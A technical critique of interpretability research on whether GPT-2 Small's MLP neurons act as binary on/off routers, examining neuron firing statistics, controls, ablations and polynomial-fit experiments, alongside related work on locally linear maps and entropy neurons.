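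When z is within about 1.645 of zero, the gate lies between 0.05 and 0.95 and the neuron is partly on. Outside this band, treating the neuron as a switch changes its output by at most 0.08. Balogh's output threshold of 0.1 for GPT-2 Small corresponds to z ≈ 0.18, where the gate is only 0.57, so a neuron just above the threshold gets the same label as one with a gate of 0.999.

The share of neurons inside the band depends on how widely their pre-activations spread, which has to be measured in the trained model. If the pre-activations were normally distributed with mean 0, 90% of them would fall inside the band at a standard deviation of 1, 59% at 2, 26% at 5, and 13% at 10. The same activation function can therefore behave almost like a switch in a layer where the pre-activations spread widely, and like a gentle curve in a layer where most of them are close to 0.

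Some neurons affect a layer's output more than others, so the share of neurons in the band is an incomplete measure of how switch-like the layer is. A neuron in the band outputs at most 1.56, so a few strongly active neurons could outweigh many partly active ones. But several hundred neurons that each output −0.1 could add up to a large total if their output weights point in similar directions, even though an on/off record lists them all as off. A good measure would compare the layer's actual output with its output after rounding each gate to 0 or 1.

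### A linear map for one input

Golden also freezes the activation functions, so nothing nonlinear remains. For GELU and Swish, Golden holds the gate constant, and for SwiGLU, holds Swish(Wx) constant and lets Zx vary. Golden then computes the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, treating the frozen parts as constants. This gives one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the output vector from which the model predicts the next token.

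Golden tested this on several families of language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the error was about a millionth of the output's spread at 32-bit precision and about a thousandth at 16-bit precision. The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, did not reproduce the output. The method relies on the linear layers having no biases, as is the case in many recent models. GPT-2 has biases, so the method would need an added constant there.

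Golden calls the models "locally linear", but states that each map is nearly exact only at the input it was computed for. Each map therefore covers one input, whereas the map of a ReLU region can cover many.

Reproducing one output is also a weak test. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix y xᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y, whatever function produced y. Golden's maps must therefore get their value from following the model's own components, and there is more than one way to do that. For example, a gated unit that computes Swish(x1)·x2 outputs 5.28 at the input (2, 3). Freezing Swish(x1) gives the map (0, 1.76), which attributes the whole output to x2. Freezing x2 and the gate inside Swish gives (2.64, 0), which attributes it all to x1. Both maps reproduce the output exactly, but the true slopes at this input are 3.27 and 1.76, so both inputs affect the output.

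Golden found that a few directions accounted for most of each matrix's effect. Some of those directions corresponded to words in the text, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and others to plausible next words, such as "most", which one Llama model predicted. This suggests that the maps reflect something about how the model handles a particular text. To apply the map test, one would have to compute and compare the maps for many texts.

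### Moving information and selecting what to write

"Routing" can refer to two different processes in a transformer. Attention moves information between positions, and the weight p_ij determines how much of position j's value reaches position i. A head's weights add up to 1, so increasing one reduces the total left for the others. An MLP gate determines how much of one neuron's output the layer writes into the residual stream at one position, and increasing it does not directly reduce other gates. The claim that region boundaries are routing decisions is about the MLP gates.

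Ma and Wolfinger separate the two processes by splitting the output of attention into two parts. One is W_O W_V h, which a token with vector h would receive if it attended only to itself. The other is a displacement from the other tokens. They describe the MLP layers as forming a fixed set of regions, and attention as moving a token's vector from one region to another.

The Geometric Lens method uses this to read out what a vector in the middle of the model represents. It makes every later attention head attend only to the current position, runs the remaining layers, and records the predicted token. One test prompt describes a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks where the Louvre is. Prompts like this mislead most models into naming one of the two irrelevant cities. Across four models and three target cities, the models' ordinary answers were right at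 most 19% of the time. The Geometric Lens at layer 20 found the right city in 6% to 61% of cases, and it matched or beat two other readout methods in every comparison.

These results suggest that the middle layers sometimes contain a correct answer that context from other positions later displaces. They are not evidence about regions, because the method never computes a region and applies to models with smooth activations without approximating those activations. Ma and Wolfinger chose layer 20 because correct answers had appeared around there in an earlier example, so the accuracy at other layers may differ.

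Attention affects the gates of the next MLP layer by changing its input, and the MLP's output changes the queries and keys of later layers. If an experimenter alters the gates of an early MLP layer and runs the rest of the model, some of the effect on the prediction may therefore come from changes in attention. Holding the later attention weights at their recorded values would remove that part of the effect, but the model may then respond differently from the original. This problem does not arise in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, because no attention follows it.

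## On/off neurons in GPT-2 Small: the firing evidence

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh claims that the on/off states of a few neurons in GPT-2 Small capture whether a token needs nonlinear processing. This claim is specific enough for the information test because Balogh identifies both the condition and the neurons that respond to it.

Balogh uses "binary routing" as a name for three observations: individual neurons are close to fully on or fully off for most tokens, certain neurons fire together much less often than their separate firing rates predict, and the on/off patterns make linguistic sense and predict the size of the layer's output. He does not claim that GELU neurons are ideal gates or that an MLP layer implements a formal Boolean algebra. He calls the comparison with Shannon's relays only a starting point, because the size of the signals in an MLP layer matters too.

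### Finding the neurons

Balogh ran GPT-2 Small on 500,000 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each token i he recorded the vector x_i that entered an MLP layer and the vector y_i that left it. He then found the matrix W and the constant b that make Wx_i + b as close as possible to y_i over all tokens, by least squares. The part that this linear fit misses is

δ_i = y_i − (W x_i + b),

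and its length ‖δ_i‖ measures how nonlinearly the layer treated the token.

Balogh calls the quarter of tokens with the smallest ‖δ‖ "linear", those between the 50th and 70th percentiles "barely nonlinear" and the top 5% "highly nonlinear". A neuron counts as firing if its output exceeds 0.1. Balogh focuses on the neurons whose firing rates differ most between the groups.

A large ‖δ‖ means that the layer departs from the best linear map, but that departure may not improve the model's prediction. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured the need for nonlinearity more directly, as the increase in a token's prediction loss when the linear fit replaces the layer. This need was hard to predict in GPT-2 Medium, where a classifier given the layer's whole input reached an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.61 (0.5 is chance).

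### Eight neurons in the last layer

The clearest results come from layer 11, the last layer. Seven neurons there, which Balogh calls consensus neurons, fire for 75% to 99% of the linear tokens but only 16% to 26% of the highly nonlinear ones. Neuron 2123, which Balogh calls the exception handler, fires for 0.4% of the linear tokens and 80.7% of the highly nonlinear ones.

These two groups leave out 70% of the tokens. Neuron 2123 fires for 11.3% of all tokens, so it must fire for about 10% of the tokens outside the two groups. The contrast between the extremes is real, but the tokens outside them account for nearly two-thirds of the neuron's firings.

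Balogh then sorted all tokens by how many of the seven consensus neurons fire. The last column gives the average length (norm) of the layer's output vector.

| Consensus neurons firing | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 fires | Output norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 155.5 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102.4 |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 |
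| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82.3 |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 |

Balogh compares this to a quorum. When the seven "agree", the contributions of the layer's 3,072 neurons mostly cancel, and a linear map would do nearly as well. When they don't, neuron 2123 fires and the layer's nonlinear computation matters. The output norm is poor evidence for this account because the size of an output doesn't show how nonlinear it is.

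### Exclusivity and firing rates

Neuron 2123 is 93% to 98% "mutually exclusive" with each of the seven, which Balogh describes as "a hard IF/ELSE in the learned weights". Exclusivity is the share of tokens on which only one of the two neurons fires, out of those on which at least one does. Neurons 2123 and 2 both fire on 18,259 of the 429,427 tokens on which at least one does, so their exclusivity is 95.7%.

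This measure is high for any rarely firing neuron paired with a frequently firing one. Neuron 2123 fires for 11.3% of tokens and neuron 2 for 78.3%. If they were independent, the figures would be

both fire: 0.113 × 0.783 = 0.0885

at least one fires: 0.113 + 0.783 − 0.0885 = 0.8075

exclusivity: 1 − 0.0885/0.8075 = 0.890.

So the scale effectively starts at 89%. The two neurons do fire together for 59% fewer tokens than they would if they were independent. But the result is easier to judge from the following table, calculated from Balogh's counts, which shows the share of tokens for which each consensus neuron fires, overall and when neuron 2123 is firing.

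| Consensus neuron | Fires, all tokens | Fires when 2123 does | Exclusivity | Exclusivity if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 32% | 95.7% | 89.0% |
| 2361 | 72% | 39% | 94.5% | 89.2% |
| 2460 | 79% | 25% | 96.8% | 89.0% |
| 2928 | 87% | 33% | 96.0% | 88.9% |
| 1831 | 69% | 15% | 97.8% | 89.2% |
| 1245 | 79% | 22% | 97.2% | 89.0% |
| 2600 | 57% | 40% | 92.8% | 89.6% |

Each consensus neuron fires on 15% to 40% of the tokens where neuron 2123 fires (third column). Under a hard if/else, these percentages would be close to zero.

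Balogh also reports a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰ of seeing so few joint firings if the neurons fired independently. With half a million tokens, however, even a weak dependence gives a tiny probability. Neurons in the same layer also receive the same input, so independence is not a serious alternative to routing.

### Eight marks on one scale

A more serious alternative is that all eight neurons respond to a single graded property of the token. Suppose each of the seven consensus neurons fires for every token below its own threshold on this property, and neuron 2123 fires for the top 11.3% of tokens. Given the firing rates in the table, neuron 2123 would then fire for 88% of the tokens at which none of the seven fires, and for no others. Exclusivity would be 100%, higher than in GPT-2, even though the eight neurons would only be applying thresholds to the same property. Some noise in each neuron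 would make the abrupt change in neuron 2123's firing rate gradual.

A real yes/no decision could also produce a gradual change if the neurons reflected it with errors. Balogh's counts allow a rough test. Suppose neuron 2123 reflects the decision accurately and each of the seven consensus neurons reflects it with independent errors. Given how often each consensus neuron fires with and without neuron 2123, each additional one that fires should divide the odds of neuron 2123 firing by about 12 on average. The observed odds fall by a factor of only 2.4 to 4 at each step. The seven neurons must therefore vary together even among tokens with neuron 2123 in the same state. This would happen if they shared a graded property or if several of them responded to the same words.

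The output norm also changes gradually. If the state of neuron 2123 separated tokens into two kinds, each with its own typical norm, the average norm at each level would depend only on how often the neuron fires there. Based on the two ends of the table, the norm would then be about 180 when one consensus neuron fires, but the measured norm is 155.5. Between seven and five consensus neurons, the norm rises by 12. Neuron 2123's firing rate rises by only 4 percentage points over that range, which would account for a rise of about 5.

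A norm that changes at all eight levels fits a graded quantity at least as well as a switch, so it cannot be evidence for the switch. It does not refute Balogh either, since binary routing of a continuous signal allows the norm to vary on each path.

### Moving the threshold

If neurons were clearly on or clearly off, the choice of threshold would hardly matter. Balogh repeated the analysis with five thresholds from 0.01 to 1. At each one, neuron 2123 fired less often as more consensus neurons fired, and he concludes that the binary description is robust.

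The firing rates depended on the threshold. The consensus neurons fired for 74.5% of tokens on average at a threshold of 0.1 and for 23.4% at a threshold of 1. So in about two-thirds of the cases that count as firing at the lower threshold, their output is between 0.1 and 1. GELU's gate is between about 0.57 and 0.87 for these outputs, so the neurons are only partly on. This conflicts with Balogh's first observation, at least for these seven neurons. Neuron 2123 is more switch-like, since its output exceeds 1 more than half the time it fires.

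The gradient also weakened when the threshold rose from 0.1 to 1. The difference in neuron 2123's firing rate between when no consensus neurons fire and when all seven do fell from 94 percentage points to 23. Balogh attributes this to fewer neurons counting as firing. Exclusivity rose to 99.3%, but part of that rise follows from the lower firing rates alone, at which independent neurons would reach about 95%.

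### The controls

Balogh compared the eight neurons with 1,000 random sets, each with seven neurons that fire on more than half of all tokens and one that fires on 1% to 10%. The largest gradient among the random sets was 53.5 points, compared with 94 for the real set. Only ten random sets had a higher ratio of highest to lowest output norm than the real set's 2.77. Exclusivity was less distinctive, since 220 random sets exceeded the real set's average, and Balogh accepts that high exclusivity is partly a consequence of firing rates.

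The random sets roughly matched the real neurons in how often they fire, but they weren't chosen the same way. Balogh chose the eight because their firing tracks ‖δ‖ more closely than almost any other neuron's in the layer, seven in one direction and one in the other. Neurons chosen this way will also track each other, so selecting them from 3,072 should give a much steeper gradient than choosing at random.

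A fairer control would repeat the selection with a different quantity, such as the position of the layer's input along an arbitrary direction. This would mean finding the seven neurons that fire less as the quantity increases and the one that fires more, then measuring the gradient. If arbitrary quantities also gave gradients near 94 points, the result would provide little evidence about routing. Balogh's confidence interval for the gradient, 93.8 to 94.7 points, does not account for the selection either, because it comes from resampling the tokens with the same eight neurons.

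The second control was a GPT-2 Small with random, untrained weights. Neuron 2123 fired for about 78% of tokens and the output norm stayed the same, regardless of how many of the seven fired. Balogh concludes that the structure comes from training. This is probably right, but the control is weak if it reused the neuron numbers from the trained model, as the result reported for neuron 2123 suggests. The neuron with that number has no special role in an untrained network. A stronger control would select eight new neurons by their relation to ‖δ‖ in that network.

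The two controls therefore suggest that these neurons carry information about ‖δ‖ beyond what their firing rates explain. The controls cannot distinguish a learned switch from a learned response to a graded quantity.

### Why neuron 2123 makes the output large

Earlier research on neuron 2123 offers another explanation for part of the pattern. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which have unusually large output weights but hardly change the ranking of the possible next tokens. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how these neurons operate and listed neuron 2123 of layer 11 as one of six examples in GPT-2 Small.

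These neurons add a vector with a large norm to the residual stream, in directions that the model's final scoring matrix maps almost to zero. The vector has little direct effect on the scores, but it increases the scale by which the final layer normalisation divides. This shrinks all the other components and moves the scores closer together, so the model becomes less confident without necessarily changing its prediction. Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this by holding the normalisation scale fixed, which removed much of the neurons' effect on the loss.

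A neuron with such large output weights increases the norm of the layer's output whenever it fires. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh finds that neuron 2123 and four neurons that fire on almost the same tokens supply 54% of the output norm when neuron 2123 is strongly active. One of the four, neuron 2910, is also on the list of entropy neurons. Much of the rise in norm from 70 to 194 therefore comes from these five neurons, so the rise is not independent evidence that the rest of the layer has changed its processing.

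The same property affects which neurons the search selects. A linear fit cannot accurately approximate a neuron that is inactive on most tokens and writes a long vector on the rest, so ‖δ‖ is large whenever the neuron fires. A search for neurons that fire when ‖δ‖ is large will therefore tend to find neurons like 2123, whether or not they mark a decision that matters for the rest of the computation.

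### Binary against continuous features

Balogh's most direct argument that the decision is binary comes from training a classifier on eight neurons to identify the 25% of tokens with the largest ‖δ‖. The classifier was right for 79.2% of tokens when given only the neurons' on/off states, and for 78.8% when given their actual outputs. Balogh concludes that reducing the outputs to on and off "loses essentially nothing".

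Always answering "not in the top quarter" would be right for 75% of tokens, and both classifiers make only about a sixth fewer errors than that. Two sets of features that are almost equally uninformative will give almost equal accuracy, so the comparison does not show that the on/off states preserve a decision.

The small advantage of the binary features must come from chance or from the form of the classifier, because the outputs determine the on/off states and so contain at least as much information. The classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and cannot apply a threshold to each output separately. A classifier that could do this could perform at least as well with the outputs as with the states.

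The decision in this test is also binary because Balogh defined it that way. ‖δ‖ varies continuously, and he set the threshold at the top quarter. When he instead predicted a continuous quantity, the norm of the layer's output, the neurons' actual outputs explained 36% of its variance and their on/off states explained 22%. Balogh takes this as evidence that the size of a signal carries additional information about how much correction to apply. It could equally mean that there is a single graded quantity, which on/off states describe less well than the actual outputs do.

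A decision tree did slightly better. It checked at most three on/off states per token and separated tokens that need the MLP from those that do not with 80.7% accuracy. Always giving the same answer scores 74.7%, so the tree removed about a quarter of the errors. A deeper tree sorted tokens into five levels of nonlinearity with 34.7% accuracy, against a baseline of 25.2%. The on/off states clearly contain some information about ‖δ‖, but a few yes/no conditions do not remove most of the errors.

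The feature comparison also used a different set of eight neurons from the consensus analysis, with only neuron 2600 in both. Balogh chose the other seven in the comparison because their firing rates differed most between linear and barely nonlinear tokens, and used them to write a short program with linguistic conditions. The program's most distinctive pattern, in which only neuron 2821 fires, was 41 times as common among barely nonlinear tokens as among linear ones. It mostly occurred at function words such as "a", "and", "is" and "the". When neuron 2600 also fired, the tokens were often pronouns such as "he" and "she".

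The patterns suggest that these neurons carry information about word class, and Balogh likens them to a part-of-speech tagger. He labeled the layer 11 neurons by inspecting the tokens at which they fire most, and he warns that the labels have not been independently validated. Word class may have little to do with the need for nonlinear processing. When Balogh measured this need by the loss in GPT-2 Medium, 13 token features, including part of speech and frequency, explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the three layers he examined.

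### Which tokens are the exceptions?

Balogh's two papers on layer 11 give different firing rates for neuron 2123. *Darkness Visible* counts a neuron as firing if the absolute value of its output exceeds 0.1. GELU's output is below −0.1 when the pre-activation lies between about −1.5 and −0.25, so this rule also counts many neurons that are mostly off as firing. By this rule, Balogh finds that neuron 2123 fires for 70.9% of tokens and that, when it does, five of the seven consensus neurons fire at 96% to 101% of their usual rates, so the mutual exclusivity almost vanishes.

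*Darkness Visible* defines exceptions as tokens with an output above 1, and counts 11.3% of tokens as exceptions. But *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* reports an output above 1 for only 6.2% of tokens, in a sample of nearly the same size from the same collection. Taking absolute values cannot explain the difference, because GELU never goes below −0.17. Either one of the counts is wrong or the analyses differ in some other way. Balogh has published code for both papers, so others can check.

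The papers also describe different exceptions. In the earlier paper, neuron 2123 fires mostly for function words and punctuation, and the next token is easier to predict when none of the seven consensus neurons fires (perplexity 5.4) than when all seven do (39.5). In the later paper, function words and punctuation dominate when all seven fire. When none does, paragraph breaks and rare word fragments are common, and the model is less certain of its prediction. Neuron 2123 supposedly responds when the model has not yet identified "what's happening".

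Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by exact repeats, which are easy to predict. The average activation of neuron 2123 changed substantially during the repeat, and it fell when they disabled an attention head that helps the model copy earlier text. This is some independent evidence that the neuron's activation is linked to predictable text, as in the earlier paper's figures, rather than to confusion.

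The information test needs one fixed condition, but "the token is hard to process linearly", "the next token is predictable" and "the model does not know what is happening" are three different conditions. A neuron could indicate one of them well and the others poorly.

The account of how Balogh chose the seven consensus neurons also differs. *Darkness Visible* lists three criteria, including that a neuron fires for more than 75% of all tokens. Three of the seven do not meet this 75% criterion under the earlier paper's counting rule.

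### The other layers

Balogh repeated the search in all 12 layers and divided the layers into three phases. Besides exception and consensus neurons, he looked for "gateway" neurons, which fire more for barely nonlinear tokens and take part in most of the patterns typical of those tokens.

| Layer | Phase | Mean ‖δ‖ | Exception neuron (firing rate) | Consensus neurons | Gateway neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
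| 0 | Scaffold | 10.9 | 2053 (9%) | 1 | none |
| 1 | Scaffold | 8.2 | none | none | 2882 |
| 2 | Scaffold | 11.4 | none | none | 2380 |
| 3 | Scaffold | 11.7 | none | none | 746 |
| 4 | Diffuse | 11.9 | none | none | none |
| 5 | Diffuse | 13.9 | none | none | none |
| 6 | Diffuse | 16.0 | none | none | none |
| 7 | Decision | 19.2 | 1990 (8%) | 1 | 690 |
| 8 | Decision | 22.8 | 589 (27%) | 3 | 2406 |
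| 9 | Decision | 28.1 | 1999 (15%) | none | 2523 |
| 10 | Decision | 35.9 | 1858 (20%) | 3 | none |
| 11 | Decision | 44.1 | 2123 (10%) | 7 | 2821 |

Balogh reads the table as a progression from single gateway neurons to distributed processing, and then to decisions by larger and larger groups. The last five layers have 1, 3, 0, 3 and 7 consensus neurons, and he acknowledges that the number does not rise steadily. Where the consensus is a single neuron, the pattern is only a pair of neurons that rarely fire together.

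In layers 8 and 10, exclusivity is about 85%. If the consensus neurons in these layers fire for 75% of tokens, as those in layer 11 do on average, independent firing would produce exclusivity of about 75% in layer 8 and 81% in layer 10. The result for layer 10 is therefore only slightly above what firing rates alone would produce.

The rise in mean ‖δ‖ also does not establish that later layers are more nonlinear, because ‖δ‖ doubles if a layer's whole output doubles. Dividing ‖δ‖ by the length of the layer's output would show whether the nonlinear share grows.

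*Darkness Visible* concludes instead that legible routing exists only in layer 11. Balogh looked for groups of neurons that fire together. He scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both neurons fire by the number on which at least one does. The highest score in any earlier layer was 0.384, compared with 0.998 among neurons he had already identified in layer 11. But when he ran the automatic search on layer 11, the highest score among the neurons it picked out was only 0.123. The search missed the group he already knew about, so it can't show that other layers have no such groups.

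### Balogh's replies

Balogh anticipates the objection that he has merely renamed the way ReLU-like functions work. He replies that the shape of GELU explains why a neuron can be nearly off or nearly on, but not why particular neurons tend not to fire together, which depends on the learned weights. The counts support this, since even the weakest of the seven pairs fires together less often than it would if the two neurons were independent. However, a continuous function also needs learned weights, and neurons that respond to opposite ends of a graded quantity will also tend not to fire together.

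He responds to the objection that spline theory already describes the layer by saying that his account adds what the network uses the pieces for. As further support, he notes that polynomials fail to fit the nonlinear part of the output, and he cites the effects of removing the layer. Both are a different kind of evidence from firing rates.

Balogh also speculates that training might favour discrete decisions because a neuron that is clearly on or off would be less affected by interference between overlapping features than one with a graded response. This explanation requires the trained neurons to operate on the flat or straight parts of GELU, and the consensus neurons often do not.

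Balogh considers limited capacity the most important alternative explanation. A layer with only 3,072 neurons may have to switch sharply because it has too few neurons for a smoother solution, and the pattern did not clearly recur in the larger GPT-2 models. On this explanation, binary routing would be a result of small models' limited capacity, not a general principle of MLP layers. He proposes training even narrower versions of GPT-2 to see whether the pattern becomes stronger, and pruning larger models to see whether it returns.

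## Whether the on/off neurons change the computation in GPT-2 Small

Balogh's main causal experiment removes the whole of layer 11 instead of changing its on/off pattern, so it is not the intervention test.

### Removing the whole layer

Balogh set the output of the layer 11 MLP to zero and measured how much worse GPT-2 Small predicted the next token, sorting tokens by how many of the seven consensus neurons fired. The last column of the table shows the rise in average loss in nats, calculated as the natural logarithm of the perplexity ratio.

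| Consensus neurons firing | Perplexity with the MLP | Perplexity without it | Rise | Rise in loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 32.6% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 31.6% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 20.3 | 25.7 | 26.7% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 19.1% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 17.6% | 0.16 |
| 6 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14.7% | 0.14 |
| 7 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% | 0.10 |

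Balogh concludes that the routing is functional. The layer's benefit per token, in nats, is nearly four times as large for tokens with the fewest consensus neurons firing as for those with the most in the table. But tokens with few firing are rare. When each rise in loss is multiplied by the number of tokens, those with at least five consensus neurons firing account for about 61% of the layer's total benefit, and those with none for about 5%.

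The routing claim is only about the nonlinear part of the layer's output, but zeroing the layer also removes the linear part. The whole 10.1% rise at full consensus could therefore come from losing the linear part. To measure the need for nonlinearity, one would replace the layer with its best linear fit at each consensus level and measure the rise in loss.

Even that experiment would only sort tokens by their patterns, without changing any pattern. A layer with no gates could produce a similar table. If a layer multiplied every input by one fixed matrix, removing it would probably hurt predictions more for tokens where its output has a large norm. Any neuron that tracked this norm would then predict the effect of removing the layer. The output of layer 11 has the largest norm when no consensus neurons fire, so part of the gradient may reflect the size of what Balogh removed.

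### Whether the layer does harm when all seven fire

Balogh also compared the probability of the correct next token with and without the layer. The layer multiplied the average probability by 1.15 when no consensus neurons fired and by 0.85 when all seven did. He calls the layer's contribution noise when all seven fire and suggests skipping the layer for those tokens.

However, the table above shows that removing the layer from those same tokens raises perplexity by 10.1%. Both results can hold because perplexity depends on the average logarithm of the probability, which gives much more weight to tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. Suppose the layer lowers one correct token's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises another's from 0.01 to 0.02. The average probability falls from 0.455 to 0.41, but the average loss also falls, by 0.29 nats.

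In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh found another sign that the layer helps at full consensus. Among 77,950 such tokens, it moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times, although it lowered the average probability by 0.02. These figures are consistent with a layer that makes the model less confident, as the entropy neurons described by Stolfo and colleagues do, but not with one that has nothing useful to add. Skipping the layer for these tokens would therefore increase the loss, which is what training minimises, even though it would raise the average probability.

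### Switching neuron 2123

Balogh zeroed neuron 2123, which changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every consensus level. Forcing it on when the consensus neurons agreed had no measurable effect either. He calls the neuron "diagnostic, not causal" and compares it to a display of the vote count, which could be removed without changing the election.

This result is unsurprising given the structure of an MLP layer. All 3,072 neurons receive the same input and none receives another's output, so switching off neuron 2123 removes one vector from the layer's sum and leaves the other 3,071 neurons unchanged. Only the final normalisation and the scoring of tokens come after layer 11. Neither neuron 2123 nor the consensus neurons can therefore trigger the rest of the layer's nonlinear computation, although Balogh describes neuron 2123 as doing so elsewhere in the same paper. If the layer routes tokens,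 the routing must consist of many gates that change together because the same input sets them all.

Redundancy could also hide a single neuron's effect, since four others fire on almost the same tokens as neuron 2123. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh zeroed these five "Core" neurons together, along with two groups he associates with exceptions. The "Differentiators" lower the scores of wrong candidates, and the "Specialists" respond to paragraph and clause boundaries.

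| Neurons zeroed | Number | Share of output norm on exception tokens | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 4% | −0.3% |
| All of these | 20 | 81% | +2.1% |

The changes from zeroing each group separately add up to 1.2%, but zeroing all 20 neurons together raised perplexity by 2.1%, so the groups partly compensate for one another. The Core neurons also matter more than their average effect suggests, since zeroing them raised perplexity by 2.4% on low-consensus tokens and lowered it by 0.4% on high-consensus tokens. This difference is real but small for neurons that supply over half the length of the output.

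Measured in nats, the 20 neurons together account for about 13% of the loss from removing the whole layer. Most of the layer's effect on prediction must therefore depend on the consensus neurons, which Balogh did not switch, or on the roughly 3,040 neurons that he does not name.

Balogh came closest to giving one input another input's on/off pattern in a small experiment on factual knowledge. For five pairs of prompts about countries and their capitals, he copied the outputs of 20 influential neurons from one prompt to the other. No fact transferred, and the probability of the copied fact changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. He treats this as illustrative evidence that the neurons do not store facts. It is weak evidence about routing, because both prompts in a pair call for the same kind of completion and may already have similar patterns. Copying outputs also transfers both the gates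 and the sizes of the signals, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on the routing claim would have to separate the effect of a neuron's gate from the effect of the size of its pre-activation. GELU multiplies the pre-activation z by a gate, Φ(z), so one can keep a token's own z and take the gate from another token. If z is 0.5, the neuron normally outputs about 0.35. With a gate of 0.05 from another token, it outputs 0.025.

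The experiment would take a token on which all seven consensus neurons fire and replace its gates with those of a donor token on which none fire. Because the neurons work in parallel, the replacement should cover every neuron whose gate differs systematically between the two kinds of token. A second run could replace only the gates of the eight neurons, to measure how much of the effect comes from them alone.

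We can test for routing by comparing the effects of gates from different donors. If the layer routes tokens into two kinds of processing, gates from a donor of the same kind as the original token should barely change the prediction, and gates from any donor of the other kind should change it in much the same way. If the layer computes a graded function, the effect should grow steadily as donors become less similar to the original token, with no natural place to divide them. Finding that the layer now applies the donor's weights wouldn't help decide between these possibilities, since that follows from the arithmetic.

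This experiment would need two controls. One would replace the same number of gates in other neurons with similar firing rates, to check that the chosen neurons matter more. The other would hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did, to exclude effects that come only from the length of the output vector. The opposite experiment, which keeps the gates and replaces the pre-activations, would then show whether the gate pattern or the size of the signals affects the prediction more.

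### Fitting polynomials to the nonlinear part

Balogh also argues that if the layer computed a smooth function, a polynomial should be able to approximate it. He tried to predict δ, the part of the layer's output that the linear fit misses, using the tenth of 100,000 tokens with the largest ‖δ‖. He reduced the input from 768 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. He then fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 on 70% of the tokens and tested them on the rest.

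R², the share of the variance that a fit explains, was about 0.04 in layer 9 and never above 0.06. In layer 11, it reached 0.26. Balogh writes in the summary that the fits never exceed 0.06 for highly nonlinear layers, but layer 11 has the largest average ‖δ‖ of any layer and the clearest on/off structure.

These fits may have used too few tokens. A full polynomial of degree D in 50 variables has (50 + D)!/(50!·D!) terms, including the constant, which gives 1,326 terms for degree 2, 23,426 for degree 3 and about 264 million for degree 7. A tenth of 100,000 tokens, split 70 to 30, leaves about 7,000 for fitting, less than a third of the number of terms in a full cubic. Balogh used ridge regression, which can still produce a fit because it penalises large coefficients, but that fit may generalise poorly even if the true function is a cubic.

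The paper does not specify whether the fits include products of different variables. Without these products, a polynomial of degree 7 has only 351 terms, and 7,000 tokens are more than enough to fit them. But such a polynomial is a sum of functions of single variables, so it cannot represent interactions between variables, and its failure would also be unsurprising.

Balogh repeated the cubic fit for layer 9 with 10, 20 and 100 directions and got nearly the same R². A full cubic in ten directions has only 286 terms, so a shortage of tokens cannot explain why that fit failed, but the choice of directions might. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that keeping only the eight directions that held 95% of the variance raised GPT-2's perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Evidently, the model does not always rely on the directions along which its activations vary most. Balogh's 50 directions also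 kept over 95% of the variance, but they may have left out much of what determines δ.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind could not identify a switch. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best cubic explains 86% of the variance of a step that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, but less than 1% of the variance of the smooth wave cos(4πx). Low-degree polynomials fit poorly when a function changes direction often, which can happen without any switches.

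Balogh also considered that there might be several smooth functions, so he divided the layer 9 tokens into clusters and fitted a polynomial in each. He did this in five ways, clustering by the inputs, the direction of δ or both. The best cluster had an R² of only 0.021. He takes this as evidence against smooth branches, but it is also some evidence against routing. If a few groups of patterns each applied one nearly affine map, a good division of the tokens would produce clusters that even a linear function could fit well.

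The clusters do not rule out such groups, because Balogh did not form the clusters from on/off patterns, and he found no consensus neurons in layer 9. A better experiment would be a version of the map test that groups layer 11 tokens by their on/off patterns and fits one linear map per group.

Paragraph breaks in layer 11 were an exception. A cubic explained 45% of the variance in δ for these tokens, and replacing the layer's output with it lowered perplexity by 0.1%, which is within the noise. Balogh interprets this as one condition with one outcome. The layer might equally be computing a smooth function that is easy to fit because paragraph breaks occur in similar contexts.

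### Polynomials in closed form

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) avoids the shortage of data by calculating the best-fitting polynomial from the network's weights. It assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, or a mixture of several, with known means and covariances. The averages needed for a least-squares fit then reduce to integrals over one variable, which have formulas for ReLU and GELU.

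The linear case has a simple interpretation in terms of gates. For a network f(x) = W2·ReLU(W1 x + b1) + b2 with normally distributed inputs, the matrix of the best linear fit is

W2 P W1,

where P is a diagonal matrix that lists how often each neuron is on. This is the formula for a region's map with every gate replaced by its average. A neuron that is on for 70% of inputs counts as a gate of 0.7. The linear fit fails to the extent that the gates of individual inputs differ from these averages in ways that affect the output.

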